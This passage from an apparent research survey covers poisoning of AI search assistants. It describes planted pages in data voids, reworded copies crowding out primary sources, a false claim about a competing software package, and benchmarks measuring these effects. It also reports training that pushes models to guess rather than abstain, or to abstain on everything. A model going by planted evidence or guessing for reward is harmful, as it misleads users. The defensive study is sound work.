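No injury or financial loss has been documented from the two hoaxes either. The false claim about cannabis gummies could lead somebody to take a product that makes them ill, a risk Gizmodo discusses. The lack of documented victims is weak evidence that there are none, since a person who buys a bad product on a chatbot's advice may never learn that the advice came from a planted page.

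### Ordinary errors without an attacker

AI products also make many mistakes about shopping and money that are unrelated to poisoning. Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims, asked free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 shopping questions, five times each. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that 86% of the questions produced a repeatable factual conflict, in which the services disagreed about details such as prices and specifications.

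That number is far higher than Podqi's because it measures disagreement between answers, which can occur without anyone planting false information. For example, two services may give different prices for a television because one is wrong or out of date. A single disagreement among many answers can also be enough to count against a question. The UK consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions on subjects such as personal finance, health and consumer rights, and found inaccurate, unclear and risky advice.

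To measure poisoning, an auditor would have to trace each wrong answer to a page and then find out who wrote the page and why. Guerra and colleagues could do this because they had written the pages themselves. An outside auditor usually sees only the answer and its citations, and the cited page may not be the source of the error. The 9% in Podqi's audit is therefore a rate of exposure to risky sites for any reason, and the share that involved an attempt to manipulate AI systems is unknown.

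### Russian propaganda and gaps in coverage

Researchers disagree about why chatbots sometimes repeat Russian propaganda. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, attributes much of it to deliberate flooding of the web, in which case the main remedy is to identify the propaganda sites and exclude them. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues instead attribute it to gaps in reliable coverage, which leave a chatbot with little else to retrieve. If they are right, publishing reliable material on neglected subjects would help more than excluding sites.

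NewsGuard's auditors test whether chatbots repeat false stories that the auditors have already identified, then trace the claims to their sources by hand. According to Lawfare, NewsGuard's first audit, in July 2024, found that 31.75% of the time, ten leading chatbots together repeated stories linked to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. The chatbots treated sites such as the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post" as local newspapers, when both were propaganda fronts written partly by AI.

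This rate applies only to questions about stories that NewsGuard chose because they were false, not to all questions about Russia or the war in Ukraine. If one political question in 1,000 touched on such a story (an invented figure), a 31.75% failure rate would affect about 0.03% of political answers. A test of the same chatbots with ordinary questions about the war would better reflect everyday exposure, and would almost certainly produce a much lower rate. The 2024 products are also long out of date, and chatbots mostly debunked such falsehoods in the more recent test that Huo reports.

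If volume explains the repetition, adding more propaganda pages should increase it even on subjects that reliable outlets cover well. If gaps in reliable coverage explain it, a single page should be enough on an obscure subject, and hundreds should achieve little on a familiar one. The live experiments with planted pages mostly support the gap explanation, since a single page was often enough in a data void, while planted posts did much worse on a widely discussed subject. But Liu and colleagues also got more citations with more posts, which suggests that volume helps too.

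The two causes can also work together. An invented scandal about a politician starts out as a data void, because no honest reporter has written about something that didn't happen. Propagandists create the void by inventing the story and fill it with their own pages, and reliable coverage is missing until fact-checkers publish a rebuttal that the chatbot can find. A wrong answer and its citation don't show which cause mattered more. To tell the causes apart, researchers could record how many reliable and unreliable pages exist for each story before they question the chatbots.

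### Curated collections and the open web

An operator can limit an assistant's searches to a collection that experts have approved, instead of the open web, which may contain planted pages. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches for Evrópuvefur, a government-funded service at the University of Iceland that answers questions about the European Union. They ran the comparison before relaunching the service for Iceland's August 2026 referendum on whether to resume membership talks.

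The researchers generated 287 questions from material about the referendum debate. A system running on Google's Gemini models answered each question twice, once from about 670 expert-written articles and once by searching the web. Five experts reviewed 449 of the answers. They scored each answer's quality and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers (35%), almost always because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged curated sources far less often, and only for being out of date. A web answer's fluency and relevance did not indicate whether its sources were sound.

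The curated system lost coverage in return. Its articles dated from 2011 to 2013, during Iceland's earlier attempt to join the EU, and often contained nothing about the events of 2026. When the articles fell short, the model declined to answer, as intended, instead of inventing something. Much of web search's advantage in answer quality came from addressing the question more often. When Einarsson and colleagues accounted for this, most of the gap disappeared.

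Suppose an operator is choosing between a curated system and web search. Out of 100 questions, the curated system answers 60 from sound sources and declines the other 40. Web search answers 95, but 33 of those answers (35%) cite a doubtful source. That leaves 62 that don't, only two more than the curated system. Some of the 62 will concern recent events that the curated archive can't cover, which may be exactly what people want to know about. But users also receive 33 answers with doubtful sources and can't easily tell them from the rest.

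Asking the model to prefer good sources worked much less well than restricting which sources it could use. Einarsson and colleagues put a list of trusted domains in the model's instructions, and the share of citations to those domains rose only from 12% to 21%. The web-search system also left out strong sources. It never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in any of the 287 answers.

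The experts flagged sources on their own judgement, and a flag does not mean that the source was planted or that the answer was wrong. They could flag an opinion column because it was a poor basis for a factual claim. The loss of coverage was probably larger than it would be for a regularly updated collection. One of the researchers works for the organisation that runs the service, although the findings are unfavourable to both versions of it.

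Einarsson and colleagues are wary of letting a public body decide which sources citizens may see, especially during a referendum. As a lighter alternative, they mention letting users choose which domains a search may draw on. A homeowner could then limit a question about lead to public laboratories and consumer organisations. If none of them had tested the filter, the assistant would have to report that it had found nothing, and the homeowner would at least know that nobody independent had checked the maker's claim.

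## Tests of whether models recognise weak or copied evidence

An operator who lets an assistant search the open web relies partly on the model to notice weak evidence. The model has to identify a claim's source, give the claim no more weight than that source deserves, and tell the user about any remaining doubt. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, and models often have one without the others.

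### What a copy is worth

Suppose a homeowner's assistant finds five pages stating that an obscure water filter removes lead. With the figures from the earlier single-page calculation, the claim starts with a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1/4, and each independent source multiplies the odds by four:

odds = 1/4 × 4ⁿ, where n is the number of independent sources

With five independent sources, the odds are 256 to 1, so the claim is 99.6% likely to be true. If four of the pages copied the fifth, there is only one independent source, the odds are even, and the probability is 50%. With two independent sources and three copies, the probability is 80%. If the original page was planted, the probability stays at 20% however many pages repeat it.

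The calculation assumes that the copiers checked nothing. A journalist who tested the filter before repeating the claim would add some evidence. A system that only counts pages would treat a 50% claim as nearly certain. A majority vote over passages, like the one in RobustRAG, has this weakness because it gives five copies five votes.

### Reliable sources and popular ones

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models give more weight to better sources. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as a country's teacher-to-pupil ratio in a given year. They then told the model that a named news outlet had given a figure and asked for its answer again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, and the outlet was one of 132 real ones with published reliability ratings. The experiment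 included about 670,000 trials.

The researchers measured how far each model changed its answer and correlated this with two things. Source discernment is the correlation with the outlet's reliability. Truth discernment is the correlation with the improvement that the claim offered:

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

For example, suppose the truth is 100 and the model first answered 80. Adopting a claim of 100 would reduce the model's error by 20, an improvement of 20, while adopting a claim of 200 would increase it by 80, an improvement of −80. A model with good truth discernment would move further toward the first claim than toward the second.

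Source discernment, measured as a correlation where zero means none and one means perfect, ranged from 0.02 to 0.06. In comparisons of two outlets on the same question, models moved further for the more reliable one 51% or 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. Ties counted as half, which pulls this figure towards 50%, but the result is still very weak. Popularity had about twice the influence of reliability (0.07 against 0.03), though both were small.

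Truth discernment varied more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. Larger and newer models were better at truth discernment but not at source discernment. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model judge whether a figure is plausible, but that to judge an outlet, the model has to know about it.

The outlets had not published these figures. Reliable and unreliable outlets were equally likely to be paired with a false figure, so a model that trusted the better outlets would not have got more answers right. The test shows only whether an outlet's record affects the model. Models might also have discounted the claims as hearsay from a user, but two models gave similar results when the researchers presented the claims as retrieved web snippets.

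Inaccurate judgements of outlet reliability explain only part of the weakness. When told to rate an outlet's reliability before answering, models gave scores that correlated at 0.41 with the published ratings. The changes in their answers correlated at only 0.46 with these scores, so the models did not fully use the reliability information in them.

That instruction still helped, raising source discernment to 0.09. Asking a model to check whether its first answer had been correct made it better at keeping correct answers. Telling it to treat the question as Bayesian updating, which means adjusting a belief in proportion to the strength of new evidence, improved source discernment but made models change their answers too much in general and abandon more correct ones.

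### Preferences that repetition can reverse

Models respond more clearly to the type of source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weights models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product. They measured how the probability of an answer changed when they added the names of the sources:

preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

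If naming a government agency as the source of answer A raises that answer's probability from 50% to 70%, the preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. On average across thousands of conflicts, most models favoured government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

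The researchers had made up every source in this ranking, so the models were responding to names that sounded like agencies or newspapers. The ranking seems sensible, but anyone can choose such a name, as the fake local news site behind the rabies story about President Trump did.

Repetition could reverse the ranking. When two social media users gave one answer and a government agency gave the other, all 13 models switched to the social media answer. To find out why, Schuster and colleagues varied how they showed the agreement. Repeated text mattered far more than the number of people who supported the claim. Two identical tables shifted the preference by an average of 34 points when they came from different users, and by 30 points when they came from the same user, whose second table added no evidence. When both users' names appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6 points.

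Telling models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect of repetition but usually did not restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, was trained to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and was also told to consider credibility. When it compared a government agency with a repeated claim that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency.

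Without source names, the two tables were equally plausible, yet seven of the 13 models gave an average probability below 3% to the option of saying that the question could not be answered. The models had to answer without first reasoning or writing an explanation, so they might express more doubt in ordinary use. Exact duplicates are also easy to remove before a model sees them, whereas copied claims on the web are usually reworded.

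### Five pages with one weak origin

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models recognise reworded copies of weak evidence. Each of its 100 main cases has five pages about something fictional, and each page shows which of the others it cites. All the citations lead back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post, a personal blog or a piece of satire. In one case, every page gives 1204 as the founding year of the town of Veramoor, but the date came from a forum user who admitted to guessing. GPT-4o-mini called the date "widely documented", while Claude Opus traced it to the guess.

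Ninety-six of the cases had a matching control in which at least two independent primary records supported the same claim. A second model judged whether each answer presented the claim as established. The first two columns of figures in the table show how often answers did so in the main cases and the controls. The last two columns come from a separate test that varied only the citation links.

| Model | Weak origin | Independent records | Links to one origin | Links to two origins |
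|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
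| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

Seven models presented 29% to 96% of the weak claims as established, and the other five did so for 0% to 5%. Those five also accepted 79% to 100% of the controls, so they were not simply doubting every claim. Sonnet rejected the most controls, 13 of them partly because the fictional pages had placeholder web addresses. With a plainer prompt that didn't mention the strength of the evidence, it accepted 94 of 96 controls and still none of the weak claims.

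The six models with the highest error rates often treated copies as independent support. Of their wrong answers, 79% cited agreement between several sources.

The exact percentages depend on the cases, which Claude Opus wrote. When two other models each wrote a new set, the average error rate of the five weaker commercial models fell from 67% to 31% on one set and 39% on the other. The five models that had made no errors on the original cases made none on either new set. The benchmark therefore separates the commercial models consistently, but it can't show how often any of them would make this mistake on the web.

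### When only the links change

The main cases and the controls differed in wording as well as in their links. A forum post that admits to guessing gives even a reader who ignores the citations a reason to doubt it. Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote 100 further pairs in which every page had the same neutral style. The two versions of each pair differed only in where two links pointed, so that the pages depended on a single origin in one version and on two independent origins in the other. By the earlier calculation, a second origin could raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 80%.

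Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus responded strongly to this change. Haiku presented 68% of single-origin claims as established, and Sonnet 53%, although both had done almost perfectly in the main test. Their good results in that test must have depended largely on the wording of the weak origins. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers tested separately, also responded strongly, presenting 18% of single-origin claims as established and 99% of claims with two origins.

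When the researchers rewrote the claims on the original pages as personal guesses, no model presented more than 4% of them as established, whether there was one origin or two. Every model therefore responded to an explicit admission of guesswork, but a dishonest water-filter maker wouldn't include one, so the neutral pages are a better guide to how models would treat a poisoned source.

The models that accepted nearly everything may have taken the links into account but needed only one apparent registry entry, in which case a second would make no difference. A model with such a low standard would still be easy to mislead.

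Copying is also easier to detect in LaunderBench than on the web, because every citation is visible. A web page may copy another without linking to it, and a search may miss the original. In a small pilot, Jiao and colleagues removed the weak original source and left only the confident copies. GPT-4o-mini then presented 23 of 30 claims as established, and even Haiku did so for 5 of 30.

They also collected 20 real cases of circular reporting, such as the story that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster. Given only pages that repeated the false claims, GPT-4o-mini accepted 12 of the 20 and Claude Opus accepted one. Opus's task was sometimes easier because its training had already covered the debunking. For ten of the cases, the researchers added the old, unsourced Wikipedia text where the claim first appeared. GPT-4o-mini still accepted seven of these and treated the old text as another source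 supporting the claim.

### Recognising a weak origin and using that knowledge

When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly what kind of sources lay behind each claim, it correctly identified 97 of the 100 weak cases. They then had it write a short summary of the pages and answer the question from that summary alone. The summaries usually left out the weakness of the sources, and the model presented 76 of the claims as established. When the researchers attached the model's own assessment of the sources to the summary, the number fell to three.

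On a subset of 30 cases, GPT-4o-mini still presented 22 claims as established after the researchers gave it a full list of the citation links. This fell to six when they told it which pages were the origins, and to zero when they gave it the conclusion, for example that everything rested on one unverified source.

This suggests building an assistant in which a capable model reads the pages once and records a verdict, and a cheaper model writes the answer from a summary and that verdict. Four OpenAI models that had done badly alone each answered 100 weak cases and 96 controls using verdicts from Claude Opus. They presented none of the weak claims as established and accepted all the controls. Recording the verdict as a fixed English sentence worked as well as using a structured data field. When Opus instead wrote a free-form summary that explained the sourcing, the models still rejected all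 the weak claims but accepted only 344 of the 384 controls, because the summaries sometimes added unnecessary caveats.

The cheaper models followed the judge's verdict, so wrong verdicts harmed their answers as much as correct ones helped. With a deliberately poor judge, they presented the weak claim as established in 159 of the 164 answers where the verdict was wrong. A poisoned page that led the judge to a wrong verdict would therefore mislead every model that relied on the judge, though Jiao and colleagues did not test pages written to do this.

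*DRNOISE* (2026) reports that deep-research agents were highly vulnerable to a single plausible document with a false conclusion, even when the available records were enough to work out the right answer. The agents often adopted the false conclusion on tasks they had previously solved.

### Why some warnings work better than others

In another version of the LaunderBench cases, a page that cited the weak origin carried an editor's note that the figure was unverified and came from one unsupported source. With the note, GPT-4o-mini presented 4% of the claims as established, down from 96%, and none of the other models exceeded 1%. The note's effect depended partly on the prompt, which asked how well established the answer was. When the researchers removed that request, GPT-4o-mini missed the note in 28 of 100 cases.

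A warning had much less effect in *Standing, Not Truth* by Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026). They asked a model to choose between two software packages based on their catalogue entries. The publisher of the worse package had added a false statement about its competitor, such as a claim that development had stopped, but no hidden instructions. With no defence, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the worse package in all 72 test cases.

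The table compares four ways of handling the false statement. The last column shows how often each one changed the model's choice between real packages with no planted claim.

| Defence | Attack succeeded | Ordinary choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name the publisher as the speaker | 72 of 72 (100%) | 6.2% |
| Also warn that descriptions are unverified | 51 of 72 (70.8%) | 9.3% |
| Attach a warning to the suspect sentence | 3 of 72 (4.2%) | 2.8% |
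| Delete the suspect sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |

Naming the publisher had no effect on the attack. The model attributed the claim to the publisher's documentation, then reasoned as though the claim were true. The general warning stated that publishers had written the descriptions and that nobody had checked their claims about other packages, but the attack still succeeded in 70.8% of cases.

The difference from LaunderBench most likely arose because the editor's note identified one claim and explained what was wrong with it. The general warning applied equally to honest and dishonest descriptions, so the model had to work out which statement to discount. The warning attached to the suspect sentence cut the attack's success to 4.2% with the same model and choices, which supports this explanation. But that warning also told the model not to base its decision on the sentence, which may account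 for some of the improvement.

The tasks also differed: in LaunderBench, a model could report the figure and call it doubtful, while the software agent had to pick a package. Even a doubtful claim can decide the choice between two similar options. Most decision support ends in such a choice, although the user can ask for more evidence first.

Louck and colleagues tested the warnings on only one model, which was unusually easy to fool. Across 13 other models with no defence, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, with rates from 0% to 87.5%. The warnings might work better on a model that already had some resistance to the attack.

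Warnings can also mislead the model. In the three cases where the attack succeeded despite the attached warning, the model mistook that warning for one from the registry about the honest package. In one answer, the model wrote that "the registry provides an explicit warning regarding the state of that package".

To attach a specific warning, a system must first find the doubtful claim. Louck and colleagues do this by asking whether the speaker has standing, or the right to make claims about that subject. A publisher has standing to describe its own package, but not to announce that a competitor's has been abandoned. A catalogue records who published each entry, so software can check standing without deciding whether the claim is true. The check flagged all 72 attacks and only 6 of 645 comparisons between real software packages or shop listings. But it would let through the filter maker's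 false test results, because those concern the maker's own product.

### Whether AI tools mention retractions

Journals sometimes retract, or withdraw, a paper after publication, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. Retracted papers should be an easier test than planted web pages because someone has already judged the source and published a notice, which the assistant only has to find and pass on. Most planted pages have no such notice.

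The research survey *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or other concerns. The model might have lacked information about the retractions, or it might have had that information and left it out.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open-weights models without web access whether papers had been retracted. He gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models wrongly answered that 82% to 88% of them had not been retracted. Often the stated reason was that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that the models were searching the text provided instead of recalling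 what they had learned.

When the models had the full text of a paper that had not been retracted, only 0.11% of usable answers described it as retracted. But the models could not judge quality from the text either. When Thelwall asked about clear errors in the research methods, Gemma 3 reported them in at least 97% of the papers from every journal he tested.

Web access should help AI tools recognise retracted papers, since they can look up the retraction notice. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. For each of 15 retracted papers, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five prompts correctly for eight of the 15 papers. Consensus,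 SciSpace and ScienceOS, which are marketed for research, did not answer all five correctly for any paper.

The overviews and reading lists are closest to ordinary use, because the user doesn't yet suspect a particular paper. Depending on the tool, they included the retracted paper without a warning in 13% to 53% of cases. A tool could also avoid this error by failing to find the paper, so a low rate does not prove that it checked for retractions.

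Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, measured how often chatbots used retracted papers and, separately, how often they disclosed the retraction. They wrote 93 questions, each asking which study had reached the conclusion of a particular retracted stem-cell paper. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in about 46 of them, or 62%. Grok 3 used retracted papers in 69 answers and mentioned the retraction in 32, or 46%. DeepSeek used only one, mainly because it invented references in 82 of its answers. Because the questions pointed so directly at the retracted papers, the rates of use are weak evidence about ordinary searches. The disclosure rates are more informative, since they show that ChatGPT and Grok both often presented a withdrawn finding without telling the user it had been withdrawn.

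*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for AI systems that write scientific reports:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

A report with 50 supporting citations scores 0.98 if one is to a retracted paper and the report doesn't warn the reader. That score looks excellent even if the main recommendation depends on the retracted paper. Because retractions are rare, a system that never checked for them could average about 0.998 across the whole literature. The survey therefore recommends testing systems on disputed or fraud-prone subjects, where retracted papers are more common.

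## Training models to weigh evidence and flag it

Models can often identify weak evidence when asked, yet still write answers that treat it as sound. Further training might close that gap. In reinforcement learning, the usual method for training search agents, a model attempts a task many times and a rule scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This reinforces whatever the rule rewards, which may differ from what the developers wanted.

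### Why ordinary scoring favours guessing

Exact match, a common scoring rule for question answering, gives 1 point if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Abstaining, or declining to answer, also scores 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than abstaining.

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) measured how quickly exact-match training changes how often a model abstains. They removed the passages that answered their test questions from a copy of Wikipedia, so the correct response was to abstain. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, abstained 47% of the time before training. After at most 100 training steps, it abstained 3% to 14% of the time, depending on the run.

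The obvious remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 if L is 1, so the model should answer. If L is 3, the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. L reflects how bad a wrong answer would be. Somebody asking about lead in drinking water might want L to be 9, which sets the threshold at 90%.

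The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that mistakes copies for independent sources, as in the earlier five-page calculation, could be 99.6% sure of a claim that has only a 50% chance of being true. It would then answer even if L were 100.

### Training that ends in constant abstention

A penalty for errors can also make a model abstain too often. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 point for success, c for abstaining and 0 for an error. This is the same rule on a different scale, with c equal to L/(1 + L). When they used a standard method to train a small model on mathematics problems with c at 0.4, the model ended up abstaining on every training problem. Once a model abstains on nearly every attempt, it has almost no successes to learn from, and the training adjustments shrink towards zero.

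Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model that stops solving problems incurs a growing penalty. The same small model then solved 21% of the problems and abstained on 58%. A larger model learned to adjust its caution to the prompt. On AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, its error rate was 79.1% when it was told always to attempt an answer and 8.9% when it was told to be careful and avoid guessing. Its success rate was only about 3 percentage points lower with the cautious prompt.

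These tasks were mazes, mathematics and Minesweeper, and none involved retrieved documents. A model can notice that its own derivation has failed, but a planted page that clearly answers the question gives it no such signal.

### Rewarding agreement with the evidence

Developers can also reward a model for sticking to the evidence it receives. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, did this for heart diagnoses based on hospital records and for bar-exam questions. Their reward was

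reward = format + correctness + 2 × grounding

Each part runs from 0 to 1. For grounding, a classifier compares the model's reasoning with each piece of evidence and subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of support. The software takes the result furthest from zero and rescales it to the same range to get the grounding score.

With Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported by the evidence rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. The share that were wrong and contradicted by the evidence fell from 11.6% to 2.4%.

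Tamo and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes reliable evidence. Their main experiments did not include false evidence, so its effect is a matter of inference from the formula. Suppose the filter maker's page supports the answer that the filter removes lead, with a result of +0.96, and a genuine laboratory report contradicts it at −0.90. The maker's page has the stronger result, so the false answer gets a grounding score of 0.98. For the true answer the signs reverse, and its grounding score is 0.02. With a full point for format, the totals are

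false answer: 1 + 0 + 2 × 0.98 = 2.96

true answer: 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.02 = 2.04

A training example like this would teach the model to repeat the planted claim, even though the correctness score favours the truth. Clean training examples would avoid that, but they could still teach the model to agree with whatever the retriever supplies.

The model's rate of wrong diagnoses fell from 56% to 30% after training, but a larger share of the remaining errors agreed with the evidence. Subtracting the published rates puts that share at about 60% before training and about 81% afterwards. A doctor who checked the wrong diagnoses against the evidence would therefore catch a smaller share of them after training.

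### How copies hide the primary source

Yang and colleagues studied a different weakness that starts before the model has any evidence to agree with. They used 1,114 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. One question is when the man who employed William Flannery as an architect entered the publishing business. Flannery's article identifies the man as William Randolph Hearst, and Hearst's article gives the year as 1887. The researchers left the genuine articles in place and added as many as eight short passages, each rewording the false claim that the year was 1890. Agents could search up to four times and received three passages each time.

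Eight copies overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that agents got right without them. The tests covered base models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters and seven agents that other researchers had trained to search. The 32-billion-parameter model switched to the false answer about as often as the 7-billion-parameter model.

The copies worked mainly by keeping the agent from finding the primary source. They matched the question closely, filled the top search results and gave the agent an answer, so it stopped searching. Yang and colleagues examined this in Qwen2.5-7B and two versions they had trained with different rewards. The agents found the primary source for 53% to 72% of the questions they had previously answered correctly when the collection held one copy, and for 20% to 31% when it held eight. When the agents found the source, they switched to the false answer 25% to 34% of the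 time, compared with 70% to 85% when they did not.

That comparison may exaggerate the benefit of finding the source, because agents probably find it more often on easier questions. Another test suggests that searching longer is not enough. When the researchers forced Search-R1, one of the seven agents, to search at least three times, it found the primary source in 29.5% of runs instead of 14.0%, but still switched to the false answer 55.5% of the time. Agents sometimes used the extra searches to look up the false answer. For a question about who wrote a song, Search-R1 searched for the wrong songwriter, found that he had written songs for the same singer, and took this as confirmation.

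### EchoSpec's altered collections and two training stages

Yang and colleagues' remedy, EchoSpec, trains an agent on altered versions of the document collection, each with a known correct response.

| Change to the collection | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Add rewordings of the primary source | The original answer |
| Add copies of a bare false claim | The original answer |
| Add copies of a bare true claim | The original answer |
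| Edit the primary source to give a different answer | The new answer |
| Remove the primary source | Abstain |

The true and false copies have the same text except for the answer, so the agent can't tell which is right from the writing style or the number of copies. It has to find the primary source.

Small models rarely search past the copies on their own, so reinforcement learning has little good behaviour to reward. The first stage therefore gives them examples to imitate, which come from a 32-billion-parameter model that solves training questions with a note on which articles to find. The researchers keep only the runs that reach the right result by a sound method, delete the note and train the small model on them.

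The second stage uses reinforcement learning with a version of the reward rule above. A right answer scores 1 if the agent retrieved the primary source and 0.25 if it didn't. Abstaining scores 1 when the source is missing and 0 when the question has an answer. A wrong response incurs a 0.10 penalty, and the agent gets a separate bonus for finding the relevant articles.

When L is 0.10, an agent that has found the primary source should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 0.10/1.10, or about 9%. If it has not found the source, a right answer is worth less, and the threshold rises to 0.10/0.35, or about 29%. Both thresholds are very low for advice about medicine or drinking water.

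EchoSpec also had to change how the training software used the scores. A popular method takes several attempts at the same question, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides the result by the standard deviation. EchoSpec leaves out the division because it can cancel the effect of the penalty the developer chose. If two attempts abstain and two give wrong answers, and the penalty for a wrong answer is L, their scores are 0, 0, −L and −L. The average is −L/2 and the standard deviation is L/2, so the abstentions end up at +1 and the wrong answers at −1 whatever L is. With the division in place, agents abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps.

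### Results and remaining errors

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. "Switched" is the share of previously correct answers that changed to the false one. TrustRAG is the filter described earlier that removes clusters of similar texts.

| Training or defence | Switched, 1 copy | Switched, 8 copies | Found primary source, 8 copies | Answered correctly, 8 copies | Abstained, source removed |
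|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Exact-match training | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| TrustRAG | 35.4% | 22.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% | 48.0% |
| EchoSpec, first stage only | 20.8% | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% | 33.1% |
| EchoSpec | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |
| EchoSpec with TrustRAG | 13.8% | 12.8% | 29.4% | 19.0% | 36.5% |

EchoSpec halved the damage from eight copies and cut the damage from one copy by two thirds. TrustRAG did better against eight copies, which form an obvious cluster, but it did little against one. The two work well together because TrustRAG's filter removes copies while EchoSpec's trained agent keeps looking for the source. EchoSpec's gains also held with two search methods not used in training.

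The trained agent was still a weak researcher, answering 27% of the questions correctly with no attack and 17% with eight copies. It was also poor at recognising missing evidence, abstaining on 37.6% of questions when the source was missing and 27.8% when it was present. The untrained model abstained more often on the unanswerable questions. The low penalty probably contributes to this, since removing it cut abstention to 20.6% in one run.

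EchoSpec's agent switched more often when the copies were written in an unfamiliar style. It switched 19.0% of the time when the same model wrote the training and test copies, and 38.8% of the time when a model from another family wrote the test copies. The agent found the primary source nearly as often with the unfamiliar copies, but when it missed the source, it was much more likely to believe them. A real attacker's pages would probably also be written in an unfamiliar style.

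The training also assumes that the primary source can be trusted. When the researchers edited that source, they counted the edited answer as correct, and EchoSpec raised the share of answers that matched the edit from 7.9% to 13.5% on one test set and from 10.2% to 16.9% on the other. An agent should update its answer when an encyclopedia is corrected, but if an attacker had made the edit, the same behaviour would spread the false claim. EchoSpec therefore defends against copies that crowd out a good source, but may make an agent more vulnerable when the primary source itself is poisoned.

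Rewarding abstention without training on copies seems to offer little protection. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a search agent trained to decline when the evidence is insufficient. In Yang and colleagues' tests, eight copies still overturned 58.6% of its correct answers, and it never abstained when the primary source was missing. The limit of four searches partly explains the lack of abstention, because on one of the two test sets the agent tried to make a fifth search in about 60% of the runs without the primary source. Doubling the limit raised abstention to only 0.5%.

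### Correct answers that contain bad material

A model given good evidence may still mix it with something false in its answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, built SelectBench, a benchmark for this problem. Each question comes with search results that contain the evidence for the right answer alongside false statements, bad advice or injected instructions. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with a reward of 1 for a complete and correct answer free of the bad material, −1 for adopting any of it, and 0 for other failures.

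Strict success, which requires a correct answer and none of the bad material, rose from 22.46% to 26.46% of the 325 test questions with the better of two scoring methods. That is a net gain of 13 questions, with 21 improving and 8 getting worse. If training had no effect, a single comparison would show a difference this large about 2.4% of the time. But Chen and colleagues had planned nine comparisons, which made a chance result more likely. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the 2.4%, the smallest of the nine probabilities, by nine, which gives about 22%. This experiment therefore can't establish that the improvement is real, though it may be.

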